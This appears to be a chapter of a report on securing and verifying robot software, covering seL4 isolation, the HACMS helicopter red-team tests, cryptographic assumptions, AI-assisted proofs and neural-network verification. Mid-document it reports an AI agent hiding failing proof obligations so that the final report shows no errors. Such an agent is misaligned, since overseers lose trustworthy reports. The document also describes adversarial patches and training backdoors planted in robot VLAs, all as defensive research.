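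The flaws above can be fixed without a proof. Giving each robot its own key and checking who owns it are ordinary good practice and take far less work. Proof is more attractive for flaws that nobody has found yet, because a reviewer may find nine overflows and miss a tenth that an attacker can use. A humanoid contains far too much software for anyone to prove all of it secure, so the practical approach is to assume that attackers will break into some programs and to prove that they cannot get any further.

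### How a verified kernel confines a break-in

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. Anyone who controls the kernel controls the whole computer. The Linux kernel, which many robots use, has tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only what no other program can safely do. It has about 10,000 lines of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes what they and others have proved about seL4.

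The basic theorem is functional correctness. The developers wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel may do, and proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. An attacker therefore cannot make the kernel do anything else, for example by sending it an oversized message. On one processor family, ARMv7, the proof extends to the binary code that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine it.

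On seL4, a program can reach memory, devices and other programs only through *capabilities*. A capability is a reference to one object together with a list of permitted uses, such as reading it or sending it messages. The kernel keeps the capabilities itself, so programs cannot forge them. An access policy describes which component may do what to which other component. For suitable policies, researchers have proved three properties:

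- Authority confinement: no component ever gains more rights than the policy gives it, however long the system runs.
- Integrity: no component can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- Confidentiality: no component can learn anything about another unless the policy permits it. This requires a stricter configuration.

Suppose a robot like Pixel ran on seL4, with its Bluetooth and Wi-Fi software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux) and its motion controller outside it. An attacker exploits a command injection in the Wi-Fi set-up and takes complete control of that copy of Linux. On an ordinary robot, the attacker would then control everything on the computer. Here, the policy gives the virtual machine no right to write to the motion controller's memory, so by the integrity theorem the attacker cannot change the controller. The theorem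 holds for every program the attacker might run.

Klein and colleagues describe such a design for a quadcopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and passes commands to a separate flight computer. The camera and Wi-Fi software run in a Linux virtual machine that the designers assume is hostile. A small cryptographic component checks every command from the ground, and only this component can reach the driver that sends messages to the flight computer. If the cryptographic component works correctly, hostile camera software cannot steer the aircraft or steal the cryptographic keys. Most of the argument depends on which components are connected, not on how the camera software works.

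Isolation does not limit what an attacker can send over permitted connections. If the learned policy runs in the hijacked virtual machine and the motion controller accepts joint targets from it, the attacker can send joint targets too. Isolation then guarantees only that the attacker moves the arms through the same connection as the policy. Whether these movements can hurt anyone depends on which commands the controller rejects. An attacker who manipulates the policy with a misleading image or instruction does not need to cross an isolation boundary.

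The trusted base of seL4 is small. The proofs assume that the processor and memory behave as documented, and that the boot code and a little hand-written assembly code are correct. They do not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long another takes. When Klein and colleagues wrote, seL4 ran on several processor families, but only ARMv7 had the complete set of proofs, so two robots running seL4 on different processors could have different proved guarantees.

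Configuration is another risk. A system as large as the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong capability can connect two components the designer meant to keep apart. The developers therefore use a tool called CAmkES, which generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with proofs that the configuration matches the description.

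A tool that checks other programs belongs to the trusted base too, unless someone has verified it. For instance, Linux uses a checker to decide whether small add-on programs (eBPF programs) are safe to run inside its kernel. According to Modern Robotics, Claude models found more than a hundred mistakes in this checker that could lead it to accept unsafe programs.

### The helicopter test

The best practical evidence for this approach comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its researchers worked first on a hobby quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. They later applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks.

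DARPA hired professional hackers as a "red team" to attack the vehicles before and after the changes. The hackers took over the original versions. They quickly got into the Little Bird's computer system and from there into its flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune. By 2013, Klein and colleagues report, the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

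The researchers then rebuilt critical parts of the software and divided the rest into partitions. DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, reports that the red team had six weeks to attack the modified Little Bird and failed. The organizers then gave the red team access to the partition that ran the camera, but the team could not get out of it or disrupt anything else on the helicopter. In a final test in February 2017, the helicopter flew near a Boeing site in Arizona with people on board while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

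The comparison is better than most in security because the attackers had beaten the earlier version of the same machine. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a system is secure, and six weeks is short compared with a helicopter's working life. The second stage of the test is more relevant to robots, because a robot maker can't promise that nobody will ever break into the camera software or the Bluetooth service. HACMS showed that such a break-in need not give the attacker control of the rest of the machine.

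The programme verified the separation between the software's parts and a few critical components, but left much of the code inside those parts unverified. On the quadcopter, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines using formal methods and kept the older code for the rest. Not all of the rewritten code has a proof as deep as seL4's, since "formal methods" covers several techniques of different strength. DARPA gives no comparable figure for the helicopter. Klein and colleagues state that much of the software on the vehicles had no mathematical basis and that nobody had proved the security of a complete vehicle.

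For a commercial robot maker, how the work was done may matter as much as the result. Boeing's own engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding, and they started from an existing product. Klein and colleagues add that the method works on the condition that the desired property follows from the architecture, that is, from which components can communicate. This holds for "the camera software cannot send flight commands" but not for "the gripper never squeezes a child's hand", because a component that is allowed to move the gripper could still squeeze the hand.

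### Cryptographic proofs depend on hard problems

Isolation protects the inside of the robot, but messages from outside, such as operator commands and software updates, need cryptography. In cryptography, "provable security" means a reduction, which is a proof that any method of breaking a scheme could also be used to solve a problem believed to be hard. For example, a program that breaks Rabin's encryption scheme can be turned into one that factors large numbers.

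A reduction also gives a minimum number of steps for an attack. Suppose the attacker's program breaks Rabin's scheme in T steps. Each use of the program reveals the secret primes about half the time, so factoring takes about two uses, or 2T steps, on average. If factoring takes at least F steps, then T must be at least F/2. For example, if F is 2¹²⁸, far more steps than any computer can perform, the attack takes at least 2¹²⁷ steps.

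Suppose somebody discovers a way to factor the same number in 2⁵⁰ steps, which a large computer can manage. The reduction is still a correct proof, but it now guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁹ steps, which is too few to protect anyone. The discovery also gives an attack on Rabin's scheme, because anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages. In some other schemes, solving the hard problem doesn't immediately produce an attack. Users of those schemes lose their reason for trusting them, but may not know for years whether they are broken.

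This became a practical concern in November 2026, when Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm for some problems about structured lattices. As the problems get larger, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than experts had thought possible. At the sizes in use today, however, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

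An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2⁷²⁹, so the new one is slower. At n = 16,384, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one 2²⁷⁴⁴, so the new one is faster, but neither could be carried out. The new attack still reduces how much extra protection a user gets by choosing a larger n, and how confident anyone can be that no better attack exists. Anthropic itself wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

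In a separate warning on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they were always there. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies have not published their methods or named the affected schemes. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves,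 the two most common older families of public-key cryptography.

A robot might install an update only if it carries the maker's RSA signature, and engineers might prove that the update program always checks the signature correctly. The robot's security also depends on the assumption that only the maker can produce a valid signature, which the proof does not establish. If an attacker learns to forge RSA signatures, the robot will install the attacker's software, even though the proof remains valid and the program still meets its specification.

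Robots may stay in service for many years, so their makers need a way to replace a cryptographic scheme. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends designing systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. For example, a robot could require two signatures of different kinds on every update, so that an attacker would have to forge both. The update that introduces a new scheme has to be signed with the old one, so it has to reach the robots while the old one is still secure. The NSA warns that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may later need costly new hardware.

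Someone who copies a robot's encrypted recordings, such as video of a living room, can store them and decrypt them once an attack on the encryption exists. Later updates to the robot will not protect those copies.

In every published attack on Unitree's robots, the attackers either obtained keys that the company had failed to protect or got in where no key was required, so they needed no mathematical discovery.

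### What proofs cost, and what AI changes

Proving seL4 functionally correct took about 20 person-years, when the kernel was 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate, the quadcopter's 100,000 lines would take 230 person-years, and a million lines of robot software would take 2,300. No commercial robot maker would pay for that much work, especially since competitors release new software every few weeks.

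Robot makers can avoid much of the expense by reusing existing proofs. A maker that adopts seL4 gets its theorems without paying to prove them again, and can focus its own effort on the few components that everything else depends on, such as the program that checks updates. AI might make the work on those components cheaper.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, rejects faulty ones, whereas an invented citation can mislead a reader. In 2026, AI systems proved 51.67% of the theorems in one test set taken from seL4 and 77.6% in another. The test sets differ, so the system with the higher score isn't necessarily better.

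*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 280 proof obligations, the small statements that must all be proved before a program counts as verified. Of these, 200 were the longest available from annotated C programs, and 80 came from Linux kernel code. The agent proved 60%, while the best earlier system proved 47% at about twice the cost. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since nobody has established that all 200 from the annotated C programs can be proved.

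One example shows what the work involves. A program goes through a list of numbers, and the agent has to prove that every number up to and including position i fits into 32 bits. This is already established for all positions before i. The agent first tries to apply that fact directly, but the proof assistant rejects the attempt because the fact doesn't cover position i itself. The agent then splits the proof into two cases. For earlier positions, the established fact is enough. For position i, the agent looks up a definition and finds that another known fact completes the proof. The older system found the same two cases but did not recognize that second fact, and used up its budget on unhelpful steps. None of these steps involves deep mathematics, but verifying a program consists largely of thousands of them, which is why it has taken so much human time.

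A success rate of 60%, or even 99.9%, is not enough for a finished product, because a single unproved obligation may hide a flaw. Philipp (2026) reports on AI-written proofs at a much larger scale, with 49,280 proof obligations and a supervision cost 20 to 40 times lower. If 0.1% of those obligations remained open, a person would still have 49 to examine. If the same saving applied to seL4, its 20 person-years would shrink to between 0.5 and 1 person-year. The comparison is rough because obligations vary enormously in difficulty and supervision is only part of the cost.

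Making proofs less work to produce would be especially useful for robots because their software is updated often, and each update resets any count of test hours. With proofs, a maker can rerun the checker on the new version, and every proof obligation that still passes is as well established as before. But Afonso and colleagues point out that changes to a program can invalidate existing proofs, and someone then has to repair them. If an AI agent can do most of the repairs overnight, the maker could release an update with the same guarantee as the version it replaces.

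AI does not remove the problem of proving the wrong thing. In one case, a transposed SSH key, the credential an administrator uses to log in to a computer remotely, passed every proof. A theorem such as "only the holder of key K can log in" is true for any K, including a wrong one. To catch the error, the specification would have had to contain the correct key, copied from a reliable source. On a robot, an error like this could lock out the technician who needs to install an urgent fix. Trying to log in once with the correct key would reveal the error in seconds, which is a good reason to keep testing software that has passed its proofs.

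In another case, an AI agent suppressed failing proof obligations instead of fixing the underlying problem. This is a more serious failure because the final report shows no errors even though part of the program has no proof. It is fairly easy to do because most proof tools have a command that accepts a statement without proof, so that engineers can postpone a difficult step. An agent whose task is to make the errors disappear can use that command, weaken the statement until it is trivial, or delete it.

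Afonso and colleagues block these shortcuts in their experiment. Their agent cannot use the postponing commands or alter the theorem, and only a complete proof counts as a success. This is simple when a researcher supplies the theorem in advance, but harder in a company where the same agent writes the program, the specification and the proof. The company has to keep the specification where the agent cannot edit it, generate the list of obligations independently, and check that each has a complete proof. A person also has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the robot that customers will use.

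## Can the neural network that controls a robot be verified?

Engineers can verify a small neural network if they can state precisely what it must do. For networks with a handful of numerical inputs, the best tools of 2026 settle most questions within minutes. They have also proved stability properties of a small controller for a simulated drone. They cannot yet verify a vision-language-action model (VLA), partly because it is too large and partly because nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what it must do.

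### Dangerous actions without a software flaw

Even if every line of a robot's conventional software were proved correct, its learned policy could still choose a dangerous action. The computer would carry out the network's arithmetic correctly, but that arithmetic would produce the wrong motion. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that learned policies are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

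Networks are vulnerable partly because they add up so many numbers. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the others by the same amount. A person would hardly see a difference, but the sum increases by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough to change the robot's action.

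An attacker who can't alter the camera's images can still place something in front of the camera. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), Taowen Wang and colleagues put a small coloured patch in view of simulated robot arms controlled by OpenVLA, a widely used open model. The arms' success rate fell to zero on the worst-affected tasks.

An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor that a hidden trigger activates. Xueyang Zhou and colleagues did this to several VLAs in *BadVLA* (2025). On simulated tasks, the altered models worked almost as well as before until the trigger appeared, and then the attack succeeded nearly every time. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

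Verification tools look for the same kind of mistake systematically. Their developers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each task consists of a network, a range of inputs and a statement about the outputs. A tool has to prove the statement or find a counterexample, an input in the range for which the statement is false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. In one group of 45 tasks, tools had to check whether networks that read traffic signs give the same answer when every pixel may change by a limited amount. The winning tool found a counterexample in 36 of them and could not settle the other nine.

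Rewording a sentence can have similar effects. Another group of tasks tests small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Each task covers a region around the numerical codes of many rewordings of one sentence. The winner found a counterexample in 662 of 1,080 regions, although the networks' developers had trained them to resist such changes. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the figure may overstate the practical risk.

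### A proof about two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can each take any value from 0 to 1. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums and this function. Suppose that y is the speed of a gripper in metres per second and that the specification is y ≤ 1.5. Trying a million pairs of inputs would never give a speed above 1, but the inputs have infinitely many possible values, so this is not a proof.

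Interval arithmetic covers all of them at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method treats the two neurons as independent. In fact they depend on the same inputs and can't both output 1.

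Splitting the problem into two cases restores the missing information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument holds with the neurons swapped. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so y is always at most 1, which proves y ≤ 1.5.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary here. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

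y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because x₁ and x₂ cancel. This is linear bound propagation. It keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, where interval arithmetic keeps only a smallest and a largest value. In larger networks it is still not exact. At z = 0 the line is at 0.5 while the ReLU is at 0, and such gaps add up over many neurons and layers.

### Branch and bound

The strongest tools combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. Such a tool first computes a bound on the network's output over the whole range of inputs. If the bound proves the specification, the tool is done. If not, it searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, usually according to whether some neuron's input is positive or negative, and repeats the procedure for each part. It can also split the range of an input. The proof is complete when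 every remaining part has a bound that proves the specification.

With n neurons whose inputs may have either sign, there are up to 2ⁿ parts, so 300 such neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, a tool examines only a tiny fraction of these, because many neurons' inputs keep the same sign throughout the range and a single bound often eliminates a huge number of parts.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete in general. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that quickly decided every such question would also quickly solve a huge family of other hard problems, including logic puzzles in which true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions.

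One group of competition tasks turns such puzzles into networks. Each input stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and a second output becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0.

A fast method for all cases exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question. Older claims that the worst cases must take exponential time relied on a further hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so a particular controller may be much easier to verify. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables.

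### What the tools can verify today

The α,β-CROWN verifier won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of these tasks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
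|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognition of 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
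| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks show how much verification has improved. They advise a pilot which way to turn, based on five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original verification took from seconds to days per task, and some runs never finished. The time limit per task is now about two minutes, and three tools settled all 186 tasks in 2026.

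The 1,080 sentence tasks inflate the overall figure of 94%, because they use small networks of about 4,000 parameters and make up almost a third of the total. In 2025 the winner settled 2,575 of 2,699 tasks, slightly more than 95%, but that year's main competition did not include the vision transformers or VGG16. On a group of image classifiers that appeared in both years, the winner's share rose from 64.5% to 80%.

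VLAs are much larger. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as VGG16. π0 has about 3.3 billion, and SmolVLA, which its developers designed to be small, has about 450 million, only about three times as many as VGG16. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG16 tasks allow only limited changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. The winner had far more trouble with the vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16. VLAs also consist largely of transformers, whose layers contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

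One competitor, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This result is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the tasks for which standard methods could find a counterexample. A tool that wrongly reported a proof might therefore not get caught. Elsewhere in the competition, the organizers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

The verifier is part of the trusted base, but verifiers aren't always reliable. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers counted as incorrect, and even the winner had one. Most of the tools output a verdict without a proof that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal.

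Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while a robot's processor rounds every result. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. A bound that holds with almost no margin may therefore fail on the robot, so it is safer to verify a slightly stricter specification than the robot needs.

The tools are likely to keep improving, and AI is already speeding this up. Claude models largely wrote the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 tasks, and the organizers counted none of its answers as incorrect.

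### Why a bigger verifier would not be enough

Even if a future tool could compute tight bounds for a network with billions of parameters, an engineer would still have to tell it what to prove. Manganaris and colleagues explain temporal logic, the usual language for robot specifications, which combines simple statements with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A specification might require that for the next ten seconds the gripper is always at least 30 centimetres from any person. Each simple statement needs a function that calculates, from the state of the world, whether it is true. Distance is easy to calculate if the positions of the gripper and the person are known, but a VLA receives only pixels. Nobody has a formula that decides, for every possible image, whether it shows a hand and how far away the hand is, and a robot with such a formula could use it in place of the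 network.

Researchers usually specify robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer must not change when the image changes slightly. This is easy to write down but much weaker. The indoor recognition tasks in the table are meant for robots, but they allow only tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a robot's wrist may move 10 centimetres during a single grasp. Covering that distance in steps of 0.02 millimetres would take 5,000 proofs for just one direction of movement in one scene. Even a complete set of proofs would show only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

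Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. One group of tasks concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers attached an image generator to the front of the controller, so the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. The specification can therefore refer to the aircraft's position, and most of the competing tools settled all 60 tasks, even though the combined network has 203,000 parameters. The proof applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can produce every image that the real camera might take, including images of shadows and oil stains.

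Many VLAs also use randomness, so the same image and instruction can lead to different actions. π0, for example, starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement by running part of its network several times. A verifier has to treat the random numbers as additional inputs and the repeated runs as one much deeper network. Extreme random numbers are possible but very unlikely, so a proof that has to cover them may fail because of actions the robot would almost never take. Leaving them out makes the guarantee probabilistic instead of deterministic.

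Proving something about one output also doesn't prove what the robot will do over time, because each action changes what the cameras see next. To verify this closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs for all of them, and calculates where the robot could be a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from this larger set. Each bound is slightly too loose, so the excess can build up. If each step makes the set 5% wider than it should be, an uncertainty of 1 centimetre grows to 1.3 metres after 100 steps. The tool then can't rule out a collision, even if the real robot would stay on course.

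*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition in closed-loop verification, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. The controllers were feedforward networks, a simple type in which signals pass once from input to output. The tools also needed a mathematical description of the machine under control, which for a household robot would have to include the people in the home.

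Finally, a proof about a network holds only for its exact numerical weights, and further training may change all of them slightly. Unlike conventional software, a network has no separate parts whose proofs remain valid when another part changes, so the verifier has to start again. This is a minor inconvenience if verification takes minutes, but a serious burden if it takes days and the developer updates the network every week.

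### Small controllers and learned certificates

These obstacles are less serious for a network designed with verification in mind. The simplest design is a small controller that receives a few measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, instead of images. Engineers can write the specification in terms of these quantities, and the tools can cover the entire range of each one.

To avoid the build-up of errors in a closed loop, researchers often train a second network along with the controller. It computes a safety certificate, a function h that assigns a number to every state of the machine. A verifier then tries to prove two statements:

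- No state with h ≥ 0 is an accident.
- From every state with h ≥ 0, the controller's next action leads to another state with h ≥ 0.

If both are true and the machine starts in a state with h ≥ 0, it can never reach an accident in the model. The verifier only has to examine a single step, but for every state. The certificate can come from an unreliable training process because the verifier checks the finished result.

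The 12 certificate tasks in the competition work this way. They cover standard control problems with two to six state variables. The tools proved six of the certificates and refuted the other six, which is useful because the refuted certificates may have looked right in tests. The drone tasks use a similar idea, a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy that decreases at every step, so the drone settles down. The drone moves in only two dimensions, and a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of motion replaces its real physics, so the proof applies to the network's imitation of the drone's motion.

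Verifying every state becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, before counting any that describe the objects and people around it. The controllers that have been verified therefore perform tasks closer to balancing or steering a robot than to fetching a snack from a drawer.

Developers can also train a network to have tighter bounds, but this usually makes it less accurate. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen used one of the best current methods to train image classifiers for ten kinds of object. One of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95% on the same images. For 66% of the images, the verifier proved that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A wider version classified 85.4%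 correctly, but the verifier could prove this robustness for only 60.3%, partly because it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

### Verifying a small module behind a VLA

Corsi and colleagues try to combine a large model with a verifiable one. Their system, FEARL, divides the policy into two networks. A large controller, which can be a VLA, reads the image and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety module. The module uses this list and measurements from simple sensors to choose the action. The researchers verify only this module, which has two layers of 32 neurons.

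In the indoor task, a simulated Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with one arm, drives to a place the user names. The safety module receives 11 distances from a laser scanner and chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. The specification consists of five rules about obstacles, which forbid certain actions when the measured distances lie in certain ranges. Each rule must hold for every list of numbers the controller could send. The module should therefore still follow the rules in the verified region even if the VLA misinterprets the instruction, detects objects that aren't there or is attacked. This also solves part of the retraining problem, because the proof remains valid however the developer changes the VLA, as long as the safety module stays the same.

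With SmolVLA as the controller, the verification certified 91.2% of the module's possible inputs in 45 minutes. The share was 78.9% with a custom-built controller and 82.7% for a simulated Unitree Go2 that walks outdoors. For the remaining inputs, a shield checks the module's action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

The certificate is also probabilistic. The verification tool, ε-ProVe, examines sample points in each region instead of computing strict bounds. The result is that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. This percentage treats all possible inputs as equally important, but a robot encounters some of them far more often than others. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of time in which the robot breaks a rule is at most

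ρ × d × μ

where ρ is the 0.5%, μ is the certified share of inputs, and d measures how strongly the robot's time is concentrated on particular inputs. If the robot spread its time evenly over all inputs, d would be 1, and the limit would be less than 0.5%. If it spends all its time in 1% of them, d is at least 100. With μ = 0.912, the limit is then 0.005 × 100 × 0.912, or 46% of the time. A real robot in a real room probably sees a far smaller part of all conceivable combinations than 1%, so the theorem alone gives little protection.

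The measured results are much better than this limit. In simulation, the SmolVLA version broke a safety rule in 2.7% of episodes without the shield and in none with it, but the shield reduced the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. The researchers then ran a version of the system on a real Stretch 2, after verifying 77.1% of its inputs at a lower confidence of 97.6%. In 18 episodes with the shield, it completed 61.1% of its tasks and had no collisions, compared with collisions in 27.8% of episodes without the shield. Eighteen episodes without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15% with the shield.

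Even a perfect proof of the five rules would depend on the laser scanner. Its 11 beams cover a half-circle, so at a distance of 1 metre neighbouring beams are about 30 centimetres apart, and a chair leg or a child's arm can fit between them. The rules also can't cover dangers that a distance sensor doesn't measure. Corsi and colleagues' example is a glass placed too close to the edge of a table, which the robot can recognize only from images.

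### Proving each plan instead of the policy

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the robot's movements instead of verifying a neural network. Given the scene and the instruction, a language model writes a program that defines which movements are acceptable. The program is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and draws on a library of physical laws, such as those for friction and the geometry of the arm. A conventional search program, rather than the language model, then looks for a movement that meets all the conditions, and a verifier checks it before the robot moves.

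The system represents uncertain quantities as ranges. Suppose the robot has to lift a cup that the system estimates to weigh between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms. The library requires that 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force with which each side of the gripper presses, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.5 and N = 5 newtons, the left side is 5. The right side is at most 0.40 × 9.81 = 3.9, so the condition holds for every mass in the range and the verifier accepts the grip. If the cup is full of water and actually weighs 0.8 kilograms, the right side is 7.8 and the cup slips despite the correct proof, because the proof assumed a mass of at most 0.40 kilograms.

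When the system certifies a plan, it proves that the joint commands meet every condition in the Lean program for all values in the stated ranges, even with small errors in carrying out the commands. If the ranges are too wide for a certificate, the system can estimate from random samples how likely the plan is to meet the conditions, and one setting lets the robot carry out the plan if the estimate is high enough. Fan and colleagues list what a certificate doesn't cover. The ranges may not contain the true values, the arm may not follow its commands closely enough, and real contact may not follow the chosen laws. The verifier also checks the conditions only at certain points along the movement, so the arm could violate a condition between those points.

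The language model also writes the conditions in the specification, and the only others are those required by the laws it uses. If the model omits a person's hand beside the cup, a movement through the hand can pass every check. Proving a plan against a specification removes mistakes in planning, but safety then depends on whoever writes the specification, which in LEAP is another unverified neural network.

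A certified plan does not guarantee success. On RoboDojo, a simulator with 42 tasks for a pair of arms, LEAP executed only plans that Lean's kernel, its core proof checker, had accepted. It succeeded in 73.8% of 420 episodes, more than any system on the public ranking. In some of the failures, it found no acceptable plan and did nothing, which is often the safest response. On LIBERO-PRO, another simulator, it completed 61.5% of tasks when it could look at the scene and act only once, and 95% when it had one chance to look again and make a new plan.

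Fan and colleagues also tested the system on a real arm, which had to put a ball in a bowl and then place the bowl on a plate. It succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, compared with 5 when the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly. In a separate demonstration with a glass cup, the verifier rejected a grip on the rim that would have slipped and accepted one on the side. But an operator had set some of the movements by hand, so the run was not fully verified.

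The same check works for movements that LEAP did not plan. People steered the real arm through 30 attempts at the ball tasks, half of them successful, and LEAP correctly predicted all 30 outcomes from the recorded movements. A VLA's proposed movements could also go through such a check, even if the network itself is unverified.

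## Can a verified safety filter protect people from an unverified network?

Engineers can protect people from an unproved learned policy with a safety filter, a small component that checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that could lead to an accident. A filter may consist of a few equations, so it is feasible to prove something about it. The proof covers only the harms in its specification, usually collisions, and holds only if the robot detects people, brakes as well as the model assumes and has a safe way to stop. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, filters prevented most collisions, but few of their guarantees carried over fully from theory to the real robot.

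LEAP checks a complete movement before it starts, whereas a safety filter in recent systems runs 20 to 1,000 times a second while the robot is moving, so it can react to a person who walks in halfway through. The filter works the same way whether a dangerous action comes from a training error, a misleading image or an attacker who controls the policy, as long as the attacker cannot also alter the filter or its sensor data.

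### A filter for a braking robot

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still. Its speed is v, its distance from the person is d, and its maximum braking is a. If it braked fully now, it would travel another v²/(2a) before stopping, so

h = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would be left between them. As long as h is zero or more, the robot can still stop in time. The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set, a set of states that contains no accident and that the robot can always remain inside. The function h is a barrier function, which means that it is non-negative exactly on the safe set and that the filter uses it to keep the robot there.

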